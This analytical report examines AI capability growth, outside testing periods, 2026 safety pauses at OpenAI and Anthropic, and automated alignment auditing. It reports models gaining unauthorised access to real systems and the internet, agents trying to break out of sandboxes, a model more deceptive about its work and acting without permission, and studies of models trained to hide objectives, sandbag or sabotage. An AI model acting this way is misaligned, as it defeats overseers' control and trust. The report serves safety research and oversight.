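METR's time horizon has a doubling time. The horizon is the length of task at which a model has a 50 per cent chance of success, where length is the time skilled people need. To estimate it, METR times people on software and research tasks that take from a few seconds to a working day or more. It then runs each model around eight times on every task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon get nearly everything right on any one benchmark, and its scores can't be compared with those on its replacement, but human time puts easy and hard tests on one scale.

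A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. It may finish in ten minutes, or fail.

METR's doubling time depends on where the trend starts:

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | about 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The measured growth rate depends partly on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task collection in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models had not changed. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which made the trend between them steeper. With a safety buffer of 4, that revision alone would reduce how long a developer's evidence stays valid from 218 days to 178.

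The January table also shows how a single step by one company compares with the trend. OpenAI released o3, with a horizon of 121 minutes, in April 2025, and GPT-5, with a horizon of 214 minutes, 113 days later. The horizon grew by a factor of 1.77, or 0.82 of a doubling. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, that growth should take 108 days, so GPT-5 was almost exactly on trend. With a doubling time of 89 days it should take only 73 days, which makes GPT-5 late, and with a doubling time of 207 days it should take 170, which makes GPT-5 nearly two months early.

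Both horizon values have to come from the same table, because METR corrected its method in March 2026 and this lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. Comparing an older model's uncorrected horizon with a newer model's corrected one could understate the jump by up to a third of a doubling, which is 42 days at a doubling time of 131 days.

Later estimates of the doubling time are around four months. Globaia gives 129 days for METR's series from 2023 onwards, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calculated 4.2 months for the horizon at 80 per cent success. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also gives roughly four months. The estimate of 89 days covers a shorter period and fewer models, so the difference doesn't mean that progress slowed after January.

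### Benchmarks that leap while the index climbs

Scores on a single benchmark can rise much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules a model has to work out for itself. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the best AI model scored about 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September.

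Opus 5 scored 159 on Epoch's index, two points below Anthropic's existing Fable 5, so it was not a jump by that measure, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. But a skill that models had almost entirely lacked can appear within months and barely change an average over dozens of tests.

The software around the model also affects the score. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The difference is larger than the gain from Opus 5 to Astra. A developer can therefore make a model much more capable at some tasks without further training, and evidence about the model gathered with the old software may not apply when it runs with the new software.

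Some jumps look smaller when other companies' models are included. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and months later Fable 5 scored 88 per cent on a corrected version. But The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already reached about 75 per cent, so Fable 5 advanced the field as a whole by 13 points.

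Percentages also exaggerate jumps in the middle of the scale. When most questions on a test are about equally hard, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing nearly all of them to passing most. Statisticians often model this with a logistic curve, on which the same gain in ability raises a score from 50 to 73 per cent or from 73 to 88. Steady growth in ability therefore produces a score that rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off.

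The disagreement about hacking ability is partly about which scale to use. AISI tracks how well models carry out cyber tasks on their own, and in May 2026 the newest models were above its earlier trend. *How good is Mythos?* takes a more sceptical view of Mythos Preview. The model's score on Microsoft's cyber benchmark was almost exactly where a trend adjusted for the logistic curve would put it, and GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview across AISI's evaluations. Both accounts may be right, because they extend different trends on different tests.

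An overall score can also hide a lasting strength in one field. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models in most generations were better at software than expected from their overall scores. A developer that tracked only the overall score would have underestimated them at the work most likely to give them access to its own code.

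### Where the measurements run out

METR's tasks have become too easy for the strongest models. By April 2026 the longest time horizon METR had measured was about 17 hours, and it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Too few of them are long enough to show where the strongest models start to fail. Writing longer tasks is expensive because METR has to find out how long each one takes by paying skilled people to spend days on it.

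Others have estimated horizons from whatever long tasks exist. *Over eight months of progress in two* infers a horizon of at least 40 hours for Mythos Preview, because the model completed two of three research tasks that would each take an expert more than 40 hours. Three tasks are far too few to estimate a doubling time. If the model had failed one more, the same reasoning would have put its horizon below 40 hours.

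The tasks are also tidier than real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. We also can't infer much from a 50 per cent horizon about jobs where one failure in a hundred is too many. METR doesn't publish a horizon for 99 per cent success, because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could change the result.

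It is hard to set a re-testing deadline from a doubling time that nobody can measure. If a developer assumes 129 days when the true figure has fallen to 89, and uses a buffer of 4 (two doublings), it would trust its last evaluation for 80 days too long.

Even a perfect series of capability measurements would show only how fast capability grows, not how well alignment evidence from one model applies to the next. GPT-5 is 0.82 of a doubling above o3, but OpenAI can't use that figure to determine whether an audit of o3 would have predicted GPT-5's behavior.

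### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Progress sped up in 2024 on most measures. Epoch AI dates the change to April on its index, where the rate nearly doubled, and to October on METR's time horizons, where it rose by 40 per cent. Epoch's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to four measures and tested how well each curve predicted results that had not been used to fit it. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration.

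The agreement between the measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measures share some data and people design benchmarks around what current models find difficult. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also cautions that its method looks for a single date on which the trend changed, whereas a real acceleration might be gradual.

These trends could occur without AI doing the research. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace to companies spending more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. This spending grew quickly because it began as a small share of the total, and the essay predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share is large. Revenue is also a poor guide to whether AI progress is accelerating. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the leading companies' combined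 revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualized 8 times in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's ten times, so the combined rate would rise as Anthropic's share grew, even if neither company sped up.

For most of 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold speed-up from its own use of AI. Its system card for Mythos put the overall gain "well short of" double. In a July note, METR (2026) explained that this could be true even if individual researchers worked more than twice as fast, because research also depends on computing power. The note's author guessed that overall progress would double when researchers were about 3.5 times as productive.

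In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its case on automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and it did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

On 5 November METR published the results of its own investigation, after eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's data, staff and unreleased models. Before October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year on Anthropic's version of the index. Since then they have risen by about 29 points a year, which is 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI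 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, mostly by assisting researchers rather than working alone. Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, but METR considered this very weak evidence, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes. Staff had answered informal polls with little thought, and making employees faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

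There are good reasons to doubt the twofold estimate. If METR includes other companies' models in the trend, the speed-up falls to 1.4 times. That figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was only catching up after trailing in 2025, but it may be too low if the other companies had tuned their earlier models to these benchmarks. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to tell by how much.

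The data also can't yet distinguish a single step up from a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. Globaia cites a group of analysts who think both explanations fit equally well. A developer can adjust its testing schedule once after a single step, but would have to keep shortening it in a loop.

The estimate still deserves weight because METR saw models that outsiders could not. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR arrived at 1.9 mainly by adding newer internal models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone fit a single step up at Mythos, with no other change in the rate.

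Suppose a developer trusts an evaluation until its models have gained five points, a threshold chosen here for illustration. If the models gain 15 points a year, the evaluation stays current for 122 days. At 29 points a year, it stays current for 63 days, which is too short for a 91-day revalidation. METR reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August and judged that it understated the acceleration under way at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An outsider who relied on that report for the pace of progress would have expected Anthropic's alignment evidence to stay current for longer than it did.

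## The record: how long testing and repair have taken, 2022 to 2026

The 91-day revalidation in the earlier example was hypothetical. Developers seldom publish how long their own revalidation takes, but they and their evaluators have given dates for parts of it. Some system cards state how long outside testers had a model before its release. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed several pauses for repairs, usually with fewer dates.

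### How long outside testers had

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing periods that companies and evaluators have made public. The list is second-hand and needs some caution. Its compiler drafted it with Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked and corrected it, and advises anyone who needs verified information to go to the originals. Most entries quote the system card or evaluator's report behind them, which at least makes a mistake easier to catch. The table gives the list's figures. The last column converts each period into weekdays, ignoring public holidays.

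| Model and release | Outside tester | Time before release | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Recruited experts | Recruiting began about 7 months ahead; length of access unknown | unknown |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Recruited experts | About 2.5 months (inferred) | about 50 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days | 9 |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
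| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Under a week | at most 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US CAISI | One week | 5 |
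| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | One week | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's counterpart to the UK's AISI. SecureBio tests models for biological risks. For o3, the 15-day figure comes from OpenAI's system card and the three-week figure from METR's own report. They may describe the same period, since three working weeks contain 15 working days.

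The testing times in the table, which fall from seven months to three days, do not all measure the same thing. The seven months for GPT-4 start in August 2022, when OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, and the list has no date on which they first got the model. The GPT-4o entry also differs from the later ones because more than a hundred people tested successive snapshots while OpenAI was still training the model, so some of their early findings concerned versions that were never released. They also continued testing for about six weeks after the launch. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says they had access for "several months before deployment", which sounds longer than the two and a half months that miclchen inferred from the dates.

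METR is the only tester with enough entries to compare over time. It had about a week each for o1-preview, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then two to three weeks for o3, three for GPT-5 and two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR may have needed less time for the last model because it had examined GPT-5 three months before. AISI had under a week, then eight days, then three working days with Anthropic's models, but three cases in under five months are too few to establish a decline.

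In the listed cases since September 2024 where companies or evaluators disclosed the length of outside testing, it was usually between one and three weeks. METR's estimates of how long a task the best models can do have doubled several times since that month. If those tasks keep getting longer, a fixed period of testing will cover less of what a model can do. For example, a tester with three working days could not watch a model like OpenAI's long-horizon one finish a week-long task.

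### What companies leave out

miclchen included only models for which somebody had stated at least an approximate period. Many others had outside testing of undisclosed length, and the missing periods could be longer or shorter than the published ones. A company has a reason to keep quiet about an embarrassingly short test. An evaluator has the opposite reason, because a short period explains why its findings are limited. METR's reports on o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both point out how little time the work took. Anthropic itself described the arrangements for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

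The list also ends with GPT-5.5, in April 2026. It has no entries for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show whether outside testers got more time after that summer's incidents.

A review from the same summer has exact dates, though it covered OpenAI's monitoring system, not a model. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to work inside OpenAI for three weeks, from 21 July to 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July or earlier, but OpenAI was expanding it while they worked, so part of their evidence was out of date before they had finished collecting it.

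Companies also choose when to disclose a pause. On 19 August 2026, the day after OpenAI announced that it had paused some training, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its own training for several weeks after incidents in July. Some of those pauses had probably begun by the time it made the earlier claim, but anyone counting pauses on 20 August would have known only about OpenAI's.

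### Time allowed and time needed

These periods show how long testers had before a release, which may be much less than they needed. If METR spends six days on a model because that is all the time it has, the figure measures the deadline, and it would be a mistake to use it in the inequality as the time that testing takes.

Of the cases in this record, METR's evaluation of GPT-5 comes closest to showing how long testing takes. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results 22 days later, on 1 August, six days before OpenAI released the model. METR reached preliminary findings on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in ten days. Both figures may partly reflect the release schedule, since evaluators who know the release date can choose tests that fit the time available.

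Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception and scheming, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it decided it had too little time to reach a conclusion. It received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo therefore had at most 12 days before the release, and miclchen reports that Apollo has indicated its actual testing time was shorter. According to Anthropic's system card, the experiments Apollo needed would have taken significant time to develop.

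That was a better outcome than a weak assessment that readers might have taken to mean the model had no problems. But Anthropic released the model without Apollo's evidence. The case also shows that the time needed for testing is hard to predict from earlier models. An evaluator can rerun a working set of tests in days, but once those tests stop giving useful results, it has to design new ones, which is closer to research than to routine checking.

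In the passage miclchen quotes, the European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI says that at least 20 business days (four weeks) of testing is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, uses the same number for substantially novel systems.

Among the models in the table, only GPT-5 has reached that benchmark since September 2024, and only if one counts the whole time from METR's first access to the release, which was exactly 20 weekdays. The work itself took about 15. AISI's three days with Opus 4.6 were 15 per cent of the benchmark, and SecureBio's period with GPT-5.5 was 30 per cent. Usual practice falls well short of what the Code's drafters thought reasonable, but this comparison can't show whether anyone broke the Code, because several of the models came out before it existed.

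Twenty business days is a judgement, and nobody seems to have derived it from measurements. It may be longer than necessary for a small update to a familiar model, but it might have been too short for Apollo's problem with Opus 4.6.

The published testing periods are less reassuring for two more reasons. Testers often work on a checkpoint that differs from the released model, as METR did with GPT-4.5. The periods also end at public release, so outside testing may not have started when staff begin using a model. The developer's own tests can begin sooner and usually cover more, so a short outside test does not mean that a model went almost untested.

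### When a finding leads to no recorded repair

Revalidation takes longer than testing partly because someone has to act on the test results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* looked for evidence that companies act on them. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that governments, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and drew 1,120 findings about leading models from them. They classified 211 findings as adverse results that might indicate a safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks, and 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk.

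For 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if the company named a particular measure, such as a change to the model or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding.

This is a demanding standard, and companies surely fix some faults without saying so or without crediting the person who found them. The figure is therefore an upper limit on how often they did nothing. Undocumented repairs also make repair times hard to measure, because they have no recorded finishing date. In almost all the cases with usable dates, a company stopped something and chose to announce it.

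### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several such stops in 2026:

| Case | What stopped | For how long | What came before a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Internal use | Unpublished; over by early July | Retraining, new monitoring, a replay of earlier misbehaviour |
| OpenAI's August pause | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger research environments, wider monitoring |
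| OpenAI's largest planned run | The run itself | Until 28 August; starting date unpublished | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI after 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | 11 days | Attempts by AI agents to break out, then fixes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Still held back on 18 November | No release; further training from the same base model |
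| Anthropic from July | Outside hacking tests, higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for most training | Sandbox hardening, real-time monitoring |

OpenAI did not publish the length of the long-horizon model's pause, which would be the most useful figure because the model went through every step of revalidation in that time. The company announced a mathematical result from the model about two months before its 20 July post, where it wrote that renewed access had begun several weeks earlier. If the pause started after the announcement, it lasted about a month at most, but it may have started before the announcement.

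OpenAI added that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since access resumed. That is encouraging, but a few weeks of limited use by staff is a small sample for a model whose faults appeared only over long tasks.

The August pause had two triggers. In July, during a test, OpenAI's models had broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a different, unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2026) notes that those rules committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and that it had never before paused parts of development over safety concerns.

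The "two-week pause" refers only to reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release, but OpenAI stopped other work too. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it halted the use of its leading models in research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided workload by workload what else could resume. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, a significant number of Astra and hacking-related research workloads remained stopped until they could meet tougher security rules. OpenAI pointed out that the pause had not halted all research.

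The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI first wanted to train and evaluate smaller models to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It set no public threshold for that evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, reports that the hold ended on 28 August, at least ten days after the two-week pause. The same post confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had therefore needed 25 days and additional evaluations to confirm what it first suspected. That time went only to classifying one capability and included no repair.

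On 20 September a research model that OpenAI was training gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

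OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its defences, and had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI fixed, and training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out that an agent might find a more difficult route. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the separate flaws they had found during the summer.

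OpenAI has also shortened the time it takes to stop a research model. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes a "control room" that can cut off research models' output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A faster stop limits the damage a misaligned model can do but does not correct the misalignment.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the launch after internal tests showed that it was worse than GPT-6 Astra in some ways. It was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often went ahead without permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, also lists honesty among the tests the model failed. However, it was less inclined to give up on hard tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that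 the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

The improvement and the faults may be connected, because a model trained to persist is more likely to keep going when it should have asked. Retraining it to ask more often could make it give up sooner again, so OpenAI would have to retest both behaviours. The company hopes to run further reinforcement learning on the same base model, according to the Journal's report as quoted by Mowshowitz. On 18 November, 51 days after the news of the cancellation, OpenAI still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back.

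Anthropic's pauses followed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents that the company reported on 30 July and a fourth, involving Mythos 5, that AISI reported on 4 August. Anthropic paused external hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own hacking tests. It also paused training in its riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, puts the training pause at several weeks, compared with two weeks for OpenAI's.

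By 31 August most of the training had resumed. According to OODA Loop's summary of the announcement, some high-risk environments were still on hold pending a manual review or better monitoring tools. Gizmodo found no date for resuming the outside tests.

### Why a pause is a poor measure of revalidation time

The published pauses lasted from 11 days to several weeks. They are unreliable estimates of R, the revalidation time. A pause starts with an incident, which may come long after the model's first version, and ends when the company thinks it can safely continue, even if the model's alignment is still uncertain.

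OpenAI's November post explains why. During research, the company can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on sandboxes and other security measures. It can therefore restart training once the environment is strong enough to contain a model that might misbehave. The 11-day stop fits this explanation. In reporting the restart, The Tribune and The Straits Times describe AI agents attacking the environment and engineers closing the gaps, but neither mentions any new test of the model's alignment.

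Anthropic's pauses were similar. The company told Axios that the pauses gave it time to install real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria. Gizmodo reports that this effort began in early April, months before the pauses, so part of the repair took place outside them. Strengthening a sandbox in June, for example, can shorten a pause in August without speeding up alignment testing.

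During its two-week pause in August, OpenAI extended its alignment training to more stages of reinforcement learning, partly to make models more honest and less inclined to exploit faulty grading. It also moved safety and alignment research to the new secure environments first. When the pause ended, the largest run stayed on hold for at least ten more days, pending evidence of alignment. If OpenAI spent most of that time gathering the evidence, alignment was the slower part. But it was also checking its safeguards then, so the dates don't show which took longer.

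Much security work is needed only once. A company that has cut its research computers off from the internet doesn't have to do it again for the next model, although it should test whether a stronger model can get out. But it has to gather new evidence of alignment for each model. Future pauses for security might therefore get shorter, while revalidation might take as long as it does now, or longer.

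A pause can also delay the checking. When Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests, it lost one of its own sources of evidence. After 20 September, OpenAI stopped evaluations along with training. Stopping tests does not harm the comparison between R and L if capability also stands still, but it does if training of other models continues. The most useful pause would stop training and keep the tests running in a secure environment, and OpenAI's decision to move safety work first was a step in that direction.

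The incidents also show that a completed check can be wrong. Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with a faulty set-up and no permitted solution, to see whether a model will go beyond its instructions when it can't otherwise succeed. In terms of the earlier calculation, the old audits had little or no chance of revealing the fault, so running them for 20 business days might not have helped. For faults discovered only in use, the longest part of R may be the time taken to discover them.

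As a rough calculation, suppose a developer gives outside testers the 20 business days (28 calendar days) that the EU's Code calls appropriate. The testers find a fault, the developer spends 14 days repairing it, and the testers examine the new version for another 28 days. The whole process takes 70 days. That total could easily be too low, because no retraining time has been published and the 14 days come from OpenAI's August pause. With the five-point threshold used earlier for Anthropic's models, evidence stays current for 122 days at the older rate of progress but only 63 at the rate METR measured in 2026, a week less than the process takes.

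If testers get one week each time, as they often have, the same sequence takes 28 days and fits easily. Some companies may therefore appear to keep up mainly because they allow so little time for testing.

OpenAI's release schedule left even less time for testing and repair. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, and its successor was due in October, four to eight weeks later. Testing for 20 business days would have taken at least half of that time, leaving too little for a repair and a second full test. Mowshowitz thought the release cycle had become too fast and that OpenAI could skip a model without serious harm. OpenAI gained more time by cancelling the October release.

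## Experiments: whether automation shortens alignment auditing

Developers can release models less often, or they can try to check them faster. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* warns that audits take a lot of researchers' time, and that people working without AI help may fall behind as models arrive faster and each audit has more to cover. Anthropic and others have since used AI systems for parts of the work, but they have measured accuracy far more often than time.

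### Searching for a planted fault

In a real audit, nobody knows how many faults the auditors missed. Samuel Marks and colleagues avoided this problem in 2025 with an auditing game. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, then trained it to hide this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective tried to find it, and three succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

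The outcome of an auditing game can depend on how much access the auditors have. In another game, about models that deliberately underperform, auditors who could only exchange messages with the models failed to identify the ones that did so. When AI agents later played Marks's game, Anthropic found that interpretability tools, which read a model's internal workings, and a tool for searching its training data were key to winning. An outside evaluator may have neither, and working faster would not make up for lacking them.

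Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and no team can repeat the game because it would already know the answer. Researchers can restart an AI agent from scratch as often as they like. Anthropic's investigator agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of its attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

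This gain is smaller than it looks. If attempts were independent, just four would give a 43 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43). Either the agents often failed for the same reasons, or the pooling step discarded correct answers. Both would limit how much a developer can gain by running more agents at once. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent, so even 42 per cent may overstate its ability.

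Anthropic built two other agents. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher describes, and in 88 per cent of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other looks for worrying behaviour by holding hundreds of conversations with a model at once, and it found seven of ten planted behaviours. However, a person has to read the many possibly worrying transcripts it produces.

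### How Petri divides the work

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a publicly available tool that grew out of this work. A researcher gives an auditor model a short instruction, such as to pose as a hospital administrator and ask an AI system to review a patient's case. In this example, the files include a memo showing that the hospital shuts down systems that recommend expensive treatments, and the system being tested has a way to switch off its own oversight. The auditor invents the files and the user's messages and simulates the tools. If an approach fails, it can rewind the conversation and try another.

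A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deception of the user and self-preservation. The judge has to pick out quotations before writing its summary, which substantially reduces how often it makes up details. Researchers sort the transcripts by score and read the most interesting ones.

Anthropic gives one direct comparison of times. Its researchers had spent more than an afternoon building a test of how far models rely on their written reasoning, and they rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes. However, they already knew what the test should look like, so the 15 minutes doesn't include the time they spent working that out.

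The judge sometimes flags harmless behaviour and misses subtle misbehaviour. When the same judge scored transcripts twice, the two sets of scores had a correlation of roughly 0.75 to 0.85. Scores also depend on which model is the judge. OpenAI's o4-mini scored worrying transcripts too mildly, and GPT-5 scored OpenAI's own models more mildly than other judges did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as an auditor, mistook itself for the model under test in about a tenth of transcripts. A developer that relied on one judge and one auditor would get results quickly, but some of them would depend on which models it chose for those roles.

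### Two hours to find three saboteurs

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence on what people still have to do, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal code, and trained three copies to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. Two harmless models served as controls. Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 instructions, with the settings the company uses before a real release. Samuel Bowman, who also reviews results before real releases, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

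He got all five right, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each control. Even if he had read nonstop, he would have had at most about three and a half seconds for each transcript, so he relied on the scores to choose which ones to open.

The automated auditor alone identified only one saboteur. Its summaries of individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage, but the auditor lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of summaries into a report. The average scores didn't help either, because all five models, including the controls, behaved erratically. All three saboteurs would have stood out against the released version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved much less. Automation made a two-hour review possible, but without that review two of the three saboteurs would have passed the audit.

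Nobody had trained the models in this game to conceal their aims or to behave well when they suspected a test. Treutlein and colleagues suggest trying both next, so their two-hour figure comes from an easy case.

### Automating the repair

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could fix alignment faults that had already been found. They chose ten faults with public tests, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). For each fault, they picked a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that had plenty of room to improve. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then looked for ways to retrain the model.

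Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, proposed a method, and wrote it up before seeing how it performed. A monitor checked the code. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one high-end graphics processor (GPU), and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising.

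The score is the share of possible improvement that a method achieves on each test:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any test shows no improvement. An agent therefore couldn't score well by excelling at one test and ignoring the rest. When they let agents optimise a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

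To see whether the repairs generalized, Chen and colleagues hid one test for each fault from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden tests. Repaired models also did better in Petri conversations for almost every fault, and the methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These are good checks, especially Petri, because its results played no part in choosing the methods.

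The human baseline came from 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had each published on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to devise a method, were paid $150 an hour, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven faults. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so a full 48-hour run with five agents would cost about $960, plus GPU costs.

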